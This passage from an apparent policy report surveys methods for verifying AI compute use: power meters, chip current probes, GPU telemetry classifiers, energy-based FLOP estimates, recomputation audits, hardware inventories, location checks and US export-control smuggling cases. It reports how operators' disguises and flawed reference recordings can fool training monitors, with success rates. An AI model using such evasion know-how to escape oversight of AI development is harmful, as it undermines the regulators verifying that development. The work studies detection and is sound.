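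A fairly ordinary meter will do, provided it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over half a second or less. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second. It fell to 32% when readings were averaged over a full second, because the high and low halves of the cycle cancel out. The two-a-second minimum assumes the meter doesn't filter out fast signals. A meter that does would need about 3.4 readings a second, so a drafter should ask for ten, which is roughly what meters of this kind can deliver.

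When the simulated operator tried to hide, the tracker still detected at least 95% of windows in 43 of the 46 settings tested. The most effective disguise hid 73% of windows. In a trial with a small language model, that disguise also required 93% more compute to reach the same result. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model, and a government determined to hide a run might accept it.

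The weakest part of the study is its simulation of inference, which Kimpson and colleagues built themselves and haven't checked against a real facility. The training side rests on published measurements. Some legitimate work is probably more rhythmic than they assumed. They mention servers that only process incoming prompts, bulk model evaluations and a slow oscillation from the A100's power controls. The 1% threshold is also uncertain, since 1% of 200 recordings is only two.

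### Current at a single chip

A probe on one accelerator's power cable can take readings far faster than a facility meter. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped one to the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of data at about 200,000 readings a second. The chip ran a small language model with 168 million parameters.

His method checks the operator's declaration of permitted work, which in this experiment was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The inspector records examples of each activity, and software learns to recognize them in five-second windows. A second set of recordings determines how unusual a window must be before the software flags it. The software never learns from examples of model training.

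The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of training windows, including training that the operator had tried to hide in five ways. Most of those windows came from the data Kimpson used to develop the method. A stricter test used a separate day of recordings with 188 hidden training episodes, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong, and it detected all 188 episodes. A quarter began while an earlier alarm was still on. For the rest, the median delay before detection was three seconds.

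An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. When the chip ran ordinary but undeclared scientific calculations, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Those alarms are correct if the agreement requires operators to declare everything they run, but they could be a fault under a different agreement.

The reference recordings are the weak point, and they can fail even if nobody cheats. In one trial, Kimpson left idle time out of both sets of recordings, and the monitor sounded the alarm during 99.97% of honest idle time. An inspector would notice that immediately. In another, he left idle time out of the first set but kept it in the second. This raised the alarm threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms during honest work, so it appeared to be working properly.

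An inspector can catch that failure by running a known training job and checking whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged 100% of the time windows from such jobs, and the broken one flagged 0.17%. The test job has to resemble the hidden work that is hardest to detect, because a partly blinded monitor may still flag ordinary training. Inspectors also have to supervise the reference recordings, since the operator controls what the chip runs during them.

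The alternative is a classifier that learns from labelled examples of training. It can identify a workload as training, whereas Kimpson's monitor can only flag it as undeclared, but it may not work outside the laboratory that built it. Kimpson tried two published classifiers on his own recordings. One labelled all of his honest prompt-reading as training. The other made that mistake in only 2.4% of windows but missed one hidden run completely.

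### Built-in counters and signed statements

Nvidia chips already report their power draw, temperature, memory use and similar quantities. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. The runs included ordinary training, disguised training, inference, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining.

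Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. It labelled 3.06% of other work as training, so a provider running 10,000 chips on non-training work would have about 300 of them wrongly flagged at any moment. When they trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on undisguised work on the ninth, accuracy stayed above 99%.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. For each of the 20 families of disguise, they tested a version of the classifier trained on the other 19. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but it ranged from 43% to 87% on the hardest disguises, whose designers knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Disguised training across several GPUs was easier to detect, at 99.6% or better, which is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips.

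One argument is that energy use eventually reveals training, because training takes three times as much computation per token as inference. An inspector can use that ratio directly only if they know how many tokens the chip processed, since a long inference job can use as much energy as a short training job.

The larger problem is who controls the readings. A cloud provider can use this classifier on its customers, who normally control only their own software. A company that owns its chips could falsify the numbers before they reached an inspector. Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring such a company requires hardware with three protections:

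- a way to read the counters that the operator can't alter,
- a signature on every reading, so that nobody can replace it or replay an old one,
- a secure start-up process that proves the monitoring software is the approved version.

The last two are forms of attestation. The chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement, such as which software it is running or how long it has been busy. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement came from that chip and that nobody changed it afterwards. A signed log is trustworthy only if the chip is, so two rival governments would have to agree that neither had interfered with the chip's design or manufacture. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) note in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that tamper-resistant readings and attested monitoring software don't exist yet.

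### Counting operations from energy

Every operation uses some electricity, so a power meter might be able to estimate how many FLOP a chip has performed. In an informal experiment in 2026, a researcher tried this on two Nvidia V100s, an older accelerator. The researcher ran 88 configurations of small language models ten times each, using two-thirds of them to calibrate estimators and the rest to test them. Across 200 random splits, the median error was 15.1% for a formula based on power, memory activity and traffic between the chips, 12.9% for power alone, and 10.4% for a small neural network.

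When the researcher tried to distort the estimates, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst configuration was underestimated by 41%. With an error that large, a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would appear to be 9.4 × 10^24, below the European threshold. The neural network was the most accurate estimator when the work wasn't disguised, but also the easiest to fool. The other test conditions made estimation easier, since all the jobs used 16-bit arithmetic and kept the chips busy at least 80% of the time, and the readings came from the chips' own sensors.

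Kimpson and colleagues asked how many hidden operations a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. The number is large because some operations use much less energy than others. On an A100, the operations they measured ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each. The number format accounts for most of that range, and the values being multiplied account for a factor of about two.

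Suppose the operator declares some 16-bit work and the inspector can confirm that it ran in that format. It costs between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending on the data. The inspector has to accept the higher cost as plausible. If the true cost was the lower one, the difference could have powered hidden operations at as little as 0.51 picojoules each. Uncertainty about idle power adds more slack. If the declared work takes up a share h of the chip's 16-bit capacity, hidden work can't exceed either of these limits, measured as a share of the same capacity:

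energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26

space limit = 2 × (1 − h)

The 2 is there because the A100's 8-bit peak speed is twice its 16-bit peak. More declared work leaves more unexplained energy but less free time on the chip. The worst case is at h = 0.42, where both limits equal 1.16. The meter might therefore fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the most the chip could have done in 16-bit arithmetic.

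That is an upper bound, and it combines worst cases that may never occur together. In trials on a real A100, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity while using no more energy than honest work could have used. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 times its capacity.

Further information lowers the ceiling:

| What the inspector also knows or assumes | Ceiling on hidden work |
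|---|---|
| Only the format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The cost of the declared work, from rerunning it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| That hidden work costs at least as much as two transformer workloads they measured | 0.071 |
| That the chip was active throughout | 0.059 |

Each row includes the knowledge in the rows above it. The second row requires establishing a chip's clock speed from outside, which no inspector can do today. Without the clock speed, rerunning the work leaves the ceiling at about 1. The third row is an assumption about the cheater's behaviour that a meter can't confirm.

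The 10,000 A100s in the introduction could perform 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at peak speed. If the results for one chip applied to all of them, hidden work at 0.41 of peak speed would total 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the European threshold. Hidden work at 0.059 of peak speed would total 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, above the level at which MIRI's draft treaty prohibits training. Kimpson and colleagues don't extend their result to a whole facility, because the operator could divide the declared work among the chips in many ways. They tested one GPU model, couldn't control its clock speed, and used its internal energy counter instead of an external meter.

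The two energy studies are consistent. A 10% error is plausible when the operator is honest and the inspector knows what kind of job is running. If the operator is dishonest, inspectors can't enforce a FLOP limit from energy data alone, although they can still detect a report that claims more work than the electricity could have powered.

### Recomputing part of the work

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, that would let inspectors check both a declared run and its compute. It works in four steps:

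1. From time to time, each chip records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint, called a hash, is a short code that changes if the data changes and doesn't reveal the weights.
2. The developer keeps the training data, the code and regular snapshots of the model.
3. An inspector reads the fingerprints from a sample of chips, and the developer has to show which declared run each one belongs to.
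4. The inspector starts from one snapshot, repeats the training up to the next, and checks that the result matches.

If the samples match, the inspector can calculate the operations in each step and multiply by the number of steps. Repeating one-thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP run takes 10^23 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could do in about three days. As in an audit of workloads, a random sample of 30 chips would usually catch an undeclared run that occupied a tenth of the company's hardware.

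The scheme needs chips that keep a log the operator can't switch off, so it depends on the same secure hardware as the built-in counters. It also needs computations that give the same result when repeated, which small rounding differences can prevent. The rounding problem is shrinking. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) report in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that inference is already exactly repeatable on the same hardware with the same software and batch size, and that DeepSeek has released software designed to keep inference repeatable in a large production model. Repeating training exactly across thousands of chips is probably harder.

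Cankaya and colleagues propose doing the fingerprinting outside the chips. Their gateway would sit on every data link between a data centre and the outside world, hash everything that passes and send only the hashes to the inspector. The operator would have to keep the original data. Later, the inspector could pick some hashes and require the operator to rerun the matching work in a secure facility. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 at random would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one.

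Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. Optical splitters divide the light in the cables, giving each side a copy of what the other's equipment sends. The operator can confirm that only hashes go to the inspector, and the inspector can confirm that the hashes arrive unaltered.

The gateway is meant to keep the results of hidden training from leaving the building, but it wouldn't stop the training itself. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs could still leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model out in less than three days. Exactly repeatable inference would prevent most of that leakage. The design also assumes that guards or sensors have ruled out any other connection.

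So far the gateway exists as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single data-centre link can carry 100 gigabits a second, roughly 2,600 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

### The false-alarm problem

Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, which sounds excellent for one chip. For a cluster of 10,000 chips with a monitor on each, the same rate gives

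10,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 1,100 false alarms an hour

If each took ten minutes to resolve, about 190 people would have to work on them around the clock.

But one alarm is too few to estimate the true rate precisely. If alarms occur at random, one in 8.8 hours gives a 95% interval of 0.0029 to 0.63 an hour, or between 29 and 6,300 false alarms an hour across 10,000 chips.

The uncertainty is worse for a working data centre, because 8.35 of the 8.8 hours were idle time, including when the alarm occurred. The monitor ran during declared inference for only 28 minutes. It raised no alarm in that time, but the data are still consistent with a rate as high as 6.3 alarms an hour per chip, or 63,000 an hour for the cluster.

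Only much longer tests can settle this. To show with 95% confidence that 10,000 chips would together produce fewer than one false alarm a day, a tester needs about 720,000 chip-hours without an alarm. That would take 82 years on one chip but three days on 10,000, so a large operator could provide the data if inspectors were sure the chips were doing only declared work.

#### Adding up a day of evidence

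An inspector doesn't have to react to every suspicious window. A facility meter produces 288 five-minute windows a day. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per window, an honest facility would have a 94% chance of at least one false alarm every day, if the windows were independent. Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows instead. For each one, they work out p, roughly the share of honest windows that score at least as high, and turn it into a weight:

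weight = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

They multiply the weights through the day and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A typical honest window, with p = 0.5, has a weight of 0.71 and lowers the product. A window with p = 0.01, which only 1% of honest windows would match, has a weight of 5. One such window is weak evidence, but five in a row give a product of 3,125 and trigger the alarm after 25 minutes.

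This rule raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days at honest facilities, a rate of 0.15% per day. At that rate, an inspector responsible for 100 facilities would deal with about one false alarm a week. The rule also detects signals that are too weak to detect in a single window. Against one of the two most effective disguises, it detected 68% of runs within an hour and all of them within six hours. Against the other, it detected 44% within an hour and 87% within a day.

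If a similar rule cut the false alarm rate of each of the 10,000 chip monitors to 0.15% a day, the cluster would produce 15 false alarms a day instead of 27,000, though nobody has tested this. An inspector could also check whether many chips trigger alarms at once, since a large training run uses thousands of chips.

Both approaches assume that false alarms are mostly unrelated to each other, but a software update could make every chip look unusual for days. Accumulating evidence would then make the inspector more confident of a false conclusion. Kimpson's results hint at this problem. A short reference recording made on one day flagged 29% of honest text generation on other days, compared with 11% in the rest of the same run.

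The probability that an alarm is real also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose a monitor detects 87% of hidden runs in a day and raises a false alarm at 0.15% of honest facilities. If one facility in 100 is hiding a run, about 85% of alarms are real. If only one in 10,000 is, about one alarm in 18 is real, so an inspector who accused every flagged operator would nearly always be wrong.

### What nobody has tested

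None of these studies measured an operating AI data centre. The largest physical test used eight GPUs, and frontier clusters have tens of thousands.

Real clusters are also more varied than the test conditions. In Kimpson's tests, the declared work came from one small model. A commercial service runs many models under changing demand, and each kind of work needs its own reference recordings. Kimpson and colleagues simulated buildings in which one job took 90% of the computing power. A building with several chip generations and a dozen medium-sized jobs might look quite different.

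The most serious gap for a FLOP threshold is in measuring training spread over several sites. Each site's meter would record only part of the run, and the power signal doesn't show that two sites are training the same model. Distant sites may also exchange results much less often than once a second, which is outside the range the tracker searches. An inspector would probably need network evidence or the cloud providers' customer records to connect the parts.

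### What a standard could require now

The evidence supports installing instruments and collecting data, but it doesn't yet support penalties based on what the instruments show. A standard could ask for the following:

1. **Facility meters.** Large AI data centres install sealed power meters that take at least ten readings a second, each averaged over a tenth of a second or less. The meters go between the chips and any equipment that smooths the power supply, because smoothing can remove the signal.
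2. **Counter records.** Cloud providers record the built-in counters once a second for their largest customers and keep the readings for audits.
3. **Material for recomputation.** Developers keep snapshots, training code, software versions and the order of the training data, so that an auditor can repeat randomly chosen parts of a run.
4. **Tests of the monitors.** Inspectors supervise every reference recording, make new ones after major software changes, and run known training jobs at unannounced times.
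5. **A trial year.** Operators and inspectors publish false-alarm rates from real facilities, along with the number of hours behind them, before any legal duty depends on an alarm.

The standard should also say what happens after an alarm:

> An alarm alone is not evidence of a violation. The inspector shall first ask the operator for the workload log covering the period of the alarm, then compare it with the recorded signals, and may require the operator to rerun a sample of the logged work. A power reading alone shall not establish that a training run was below a compute threshold.

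## Finding undeclared chips and data centres

A sealed meter can show that a declared data centre did no training all year, but the company could still have trained a model in a building that inspectors didn't know about. This is the completeness problem. Meters, logs and audits all start from a list of hardware, so improving them won't reveal hardware that was left off the list.

A standard needs an inventory that records every accelerator's owner and location, and a way to check that inventory against evidence the owners didn't supply. The check has to look for registered chips that aren't where the inventory places them, and for chips that were never registered. Inspectors can find missing registered chips by sampling the inventory, but they can't find unregistered chips that way.

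### How complete the inventory has to be

Suppose a country has one million H100-equivalents and its inventory misses 3% of them. If someone gathers those 30,000 chips in one place and runs them at 35% utilisation, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes

10^26 FLOP ÷ (30,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.35) ≈ 9.6 × 10^6 s ≈ 111 days

An inventory that is 97% complete therefore leaves enough undeclared compute for about three such runs a year. A drafter can decide how complete the inventory should be by working backwards from the time inspectors need to find a hidden cluster. The last two columns use an assumed search time of one year.

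| Size of the run | Time on 30,000 H100-equivalents | Missing chips that would take a year | Share of one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 27 hours | 92 | 0.009% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 11 days | 920 | 0.09% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 111 days | 9,200 | 0.9% |

The inventory has to be a little over 99% complete for a limit of 10^26 FLOP, and about 99.99% complete for the 10^24 limit in MIRI's draft treaty. The higher figure is probably unachievable for any product that people buy, resell, break and throw away. MIRI lists large hidden clusters as a remaining problem for its treaty.

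The standard should state the tolerance for untracked chips as a number of chips. For a country with ten million H100-equivalents, the tolerance is still only 9,200, or 0.09% of its stock.

These figures assume that the missing chips work together. A thousand servers scattered across a thousand offices are much less dangerous than one cluster of the same total size, so inspectors should care most about bulk losses. But distance between chips is less of an obstacle to training than it used to be. Ansari reports that start-ups have already pre-trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections.

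### Building the inventory

An inventory can start from the chip maker's sales records, but these often show only the first buyer. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), which cites an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

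A registry extends the record past the first sale by giving each chip an identity and following it until someone destroys it. The most useful rule makes both sides of a sale report it:

> The manufacturer shall register each accelerator before it leaves the factory. Each owner shall report any sale, move or destruction of the accelerator within 14 days, and remains responsible for it until the new owner confirms receipt.

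Chips already in use are harder to register than new ones. A registry that opens in 2027 would start with none of them on record, and their owners would have to register them voluntarily or under threat of a penalty. The regulator could at least use chip makers' past sales to work out how many registrations to expect.

Customs records provide a rough check for undeclared chips, because a properly declared shipment appears in the statistics of both countries. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with smuggling on that scale. Customs statistics cover all servers, so the gap suggests a trade route to investigate but doesn't identify individual chips.

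### Location from signal delay

A location check can test whether a registered chip is still in the right country. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long that took. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so

greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km/s ÷ 2

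Through fibre, each millisecond of round-trip delay allows at most 100 kilometres between a server and a chip. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds is therefore no more than 200 kilometres away. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, or 17 at the full speed of light.

The owner can slow the signal down but can't speed it up, so as long as a chip's key stays inside it, the chip can't seem closer than it is. For this reason the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, prefers signal delay to GPS. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes signal delay as much less precise than GPS but difficult to falsify. The report also judges the software feasible and fairly cheap, and Ansari quotes its estimate of under $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen servers.

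A slow response is weak evidence of a chip's location, because a 30-millisecond delay could come from a chip 3,000 kilometres away or from a nearby chip on a badly routed network. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two data centres in the same city.

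Chips that don't respond are a bigger difficulty. Suppose 1% of chips held by honest owners don't respond in a given month because they are broken, switched off or cut off from the internet for security. In a stock of one million, that makes 10,000 unresponsive chips, more than the 9,200 needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so someone has to check in person.

### Inspections

Inspecting a random sample of chips is an effective way to detect missing ones. If 0.9% of the registered chips are missing and an inspector checks 330 at random from the whole stock, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is about 95%. To detect a shortfall the size of the tolerance for 10^24 FLOP with the same confidence, the inspector would need to check about 33,000.

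CSET's researchers compared in-person, postal and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, asking whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and geolocation by signal delay passed all four tests. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay did. Feldgoise still wants inspections as a follow-up, which makes sense for chips that don't respond to location checks.

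Advance notice weakens an inspection. Allen's 2025 *Written Testimony* to the House science committee cites reporting that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming deceived the inspectors about which machines they were seeing. Inspectors should therefore arrive at short notice and check each chip's cryptographic identity instead of the label on the case.

### Satellite images and power connections

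Outsiders can also look for buildings, the only approach here that doesn't start from a known chip. In the best-known public method, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers find sites through news and satellite images, then study the images along with permits and company statements to estimate power capacity, computing capacity and cost. Cooling equipment is the most useful evidence because a large site needs rows of chillers, which are hard to hide, and their number and size indicate how much heat the building produces.

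For example, Epoch AI's entry *Google Omaha* lists a site in Nebraska as having 237 megawatts of power for computing equipment and 199,000 H100-equivalents. It projects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents there by the third quarter of 2028.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* claims to estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins". This is Epoch's own assessment, so a regulator should compare the estimates with metered figures from sites that agree to share their records before relying on them. The power estimate is probably much more accurate than the chip estimate. In the Omaha figures, each H100-equivalent takes 1.19 kilowatts now and 0.44 kilowatts in 2028, because newer chips do more work per watt. An analyst who measured the power perfectly but assumed the wrong generation of chips could misestimate computing capacity by a factor of 2.7.

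At the same ratios, a hidden site could be small. The 30,000 missing chips in the example would need about 36 megawatts at today's Omaha ratio and 13 at the projected one. The 9,200 chips in the table would need between 4 and 11. An analyst who is good at finding campuses of several hundred megawatts in satellite images may overlook a building that size.

Electricity companies can detect medium-sized sites more easily, because operators have to ask them for a connection. A standard could require the companies to report every new connection above a few megawatts, along with the customer's stated purpose, and inspectors could compare these reports with the inventory. Ansari points out that power use alone can't distinguish AI from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and suggests infrared images of waste heat as another clue. Both kinds of evidence would produce a list of buildings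 to visit, most of which would turn out to be legitimate.

### US chip export controls as a test

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and its experience is the best available evidence of how well a government can track hardware after it is sold. The controls are meant to keep chips out of certain countries, which is simpler than counting every chip.

Licence conditions have mostly dealt with what happens before shipment. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, began on 13 January 2026 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States and a requirement that the Chinese buyer screen its own customers. The testing confirms which chip is being exported,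 but it can't show where the chip is a year later.

Under a US programme for approved foreign data centres, the host government may have to give security assurances and agree to on-site reviews, according to Capacity's *New rules could boost Nvidia's sales to China under strict oversight*. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia on condition that both met security and reporting requirements, but its announcement didn't specify what they must report. A report listing each chip's identity and location would start an inventory, but an annual letter of assurance would add almost nothing to one.

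After shipment, BIS relies on trade data, intelligence, tips, companies that report themselves, and visits to foreign buyers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls the agency's resources extremely constrained.

#### Prosecutions

In the largest known case, the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of AI chips to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. A broker has since pleaded guilty, The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man whom they accuse of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). Prosecutors in Taiwan had indicted nine people in August over exports of Nvidia's B300.

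A regulator needs to convert these sums of money into numbers of chips. At an assumed $40,000 per H100-equivalent, $2.5 billion buys about 62,500. That many chips in one cluster could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in under eight weeks, so a single conspiracy could exceed the whole tolerance in the table several times over.

#### Estimates of the total

Researchers have tried to estimate how much chip diversion the authorities miss. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives one range. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives another, at 90% confidence.

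| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips |
| An estimate quoted by Tavenner | 2024 and 2025 | More than 450,000 chips |
| Epoch AI, indictments and reporting only | Through 2025 | Nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI, including undetected smuggling | Through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, median 660,000 |

Epoch AI's lower limit for diverted compute roughly equals the total from indictments and press reports, so most of its uncertainty is about how much diversion has gone unnoticed. If its median is correct, a little over half of the diverted compute has gone unnoticed, and if its upper limit is correct, about four-fifths has. Feldgoise says there isn't enough evidence to tell whether the hidden share is nearer 50% or 90%.

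Even a small share of diverted chips matters when enforcing a training threshold. Half a percent of ten million H100-equivalents is 50,000, enough for 10^26 FLOP in 67 days. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the diversion in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent" and that smuggling is a "nonfactor" compared with the computing power China already has, which may be a fair reply only to someone worried about China's total capacity.

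#### What exposed the diversion

Most of the discoveries came from sources other than exporters' own paperwork. US authorities hid tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters investigation quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS warns that the data are patchy and probably unreliable. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found public procurement records of Chinese universities buying at least 56 restricted chips.

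C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that both governments are investigating over suspected diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had "counted every one" of its GPUs there. A shared registry and a location check would let outsiders check these claims themselves.

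Two newer methods find chips through information exposed while they are in use. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 B300 chips through monitoring software that their operators had left open to the internet, at IP addresses registered in China. Lava cautioned that the hardware might be elsewhere and that the finding doesn't establish a violation.

In November the researcher Will Depue showed that a model's published weights can retain traces of the random numbers used to start its training, and these numbers differ between types of GPU. He linked six models from four Chinese companies to Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, and his method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose hardware was already public, according to Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*. The traces don't show where the chips were, so they can't distinguish smuggled chips from those rented abroad.

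Tips from insiders may reveal more than any of these techniques. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward whistleblowers who report illegal chip exports (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026).

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Members of both houses of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Senate version would have required built-in location verification within 180 days, followed by a one-year study of further measures, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. A House committee approved the House version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026.

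*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to attach the act to the annual defence bill, and that the last senator whose consent it needed gave it on 3 December. The act is not yet law because Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

The act's usefulness will depend on which tracking methods the Commerce Department accepts. Eastland says the act would direct the department to require a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes a draft with three options: inspections, statements by companies, or timed signals. A company's statement repeats what the exporter already claims, and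 CSET found inventory software insecure. If the department accepts the weakest option, the act will create a lot of paperwork but uncover few undeclared chips.

Nvidia has built its own system, Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a program that records the condition of their chips, confirms the chips' identity cryptographically and estimates their location from network delays. Nvidia launched it as an optional management tool, but on 30 November 2026 the company said that "neoclouds" (cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use it, so that BIS can check chips' identities and locations during audits. Nvidia also promised physical inspections after delivery.

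TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia has announced no penalties for refusing it. Nvidia has also given no starting date. The number of GPUs covered is small compared with estimates of how many chips have been diverted, and the customers who accept the software are probably not the ones diverting them. A count of the chips Nvidia sold abroad that the software doesn't cover would be more useful for an inventory.

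### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia's November announcement supports Foster, since a company is unlikely to require its customers to use something that can't work.

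A more serious objection is that location features could weaken the security of the systems they run on, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*. In August 2025 Nvidia argued against "kill switches and backdoors", which it said would give hackers a way in, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, replies that a location check is nothing like the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device that let the US government read private messages.

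The reply is right about backdoors, because a chip can answer a timed signal without letting anyone read its data or switch it off. But any extra program can have flaws. Lava also found a serious flaw that let an outsider crash a widely used Nvidia monitoring tool. The study in the Senate version would cover workload verification too, so critics have some reason to expect the requirements to grow.

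China's government objects to surveillance. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for location tracking. The CAIS Action Fund says that companies would hold the location data and tell the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That arrangement may satisfy a customer in Malaysia, but it can't satisfy Beijing, which has no way to check what an American company tells the US government. A treaty inventory would therefore need servers and software that both sides could inspect.

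Some industry groups also fear losing sales to competitors whose chips don't report their location. Supporters answer that verification would let the United States approve more exports, because officials who can't follow individual chips have to restrict whole countries. Events in November 2026 support this argument. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the Commerce Department announced limits on shipments to Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and that Nvidia had warned in July that the proposal could materially affect its business.

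Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that location data, however accurate, can't show who is using a chip. A GPU in Singapore may serve an American company or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. An inspector who finds every chip where the inventory places it still needs the cloud provider's customer records and the developer's compute account to learn who used the chips and for what.

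## Lessons from nuclear material, power-plant emissions and supercomputers

Nuclear inspectors have spent half a century checking declared stocks of plutonium and looking for undeclared ones. Environmental regulators have had to rely on instruments that polluters own, and export officials have already tried to define a dangerous amount of computing power. Their experience gives people drafting compute monitoring standards some idea of which rules work and how much error remains.

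### Accounting for plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't use civilian nuclear material to make them. Its basic unit is the "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium it is 8 kilograms. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that critics think the IAEA's quantities are too high by a factor of perhaps two to eight.

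The IAEA also estimates how long a country would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Plutonium metal would take seven to ten days, and plutonium in spent fuel one to three months. Inspectors time their visits accordingly, typically every one, three or twelve months. A compute standard can schedule inspections the same way. If a hidden cluster would need 111 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP, as in the earlier example, a quarterly inspection would come before the run finished, but a yearly one could come too late.

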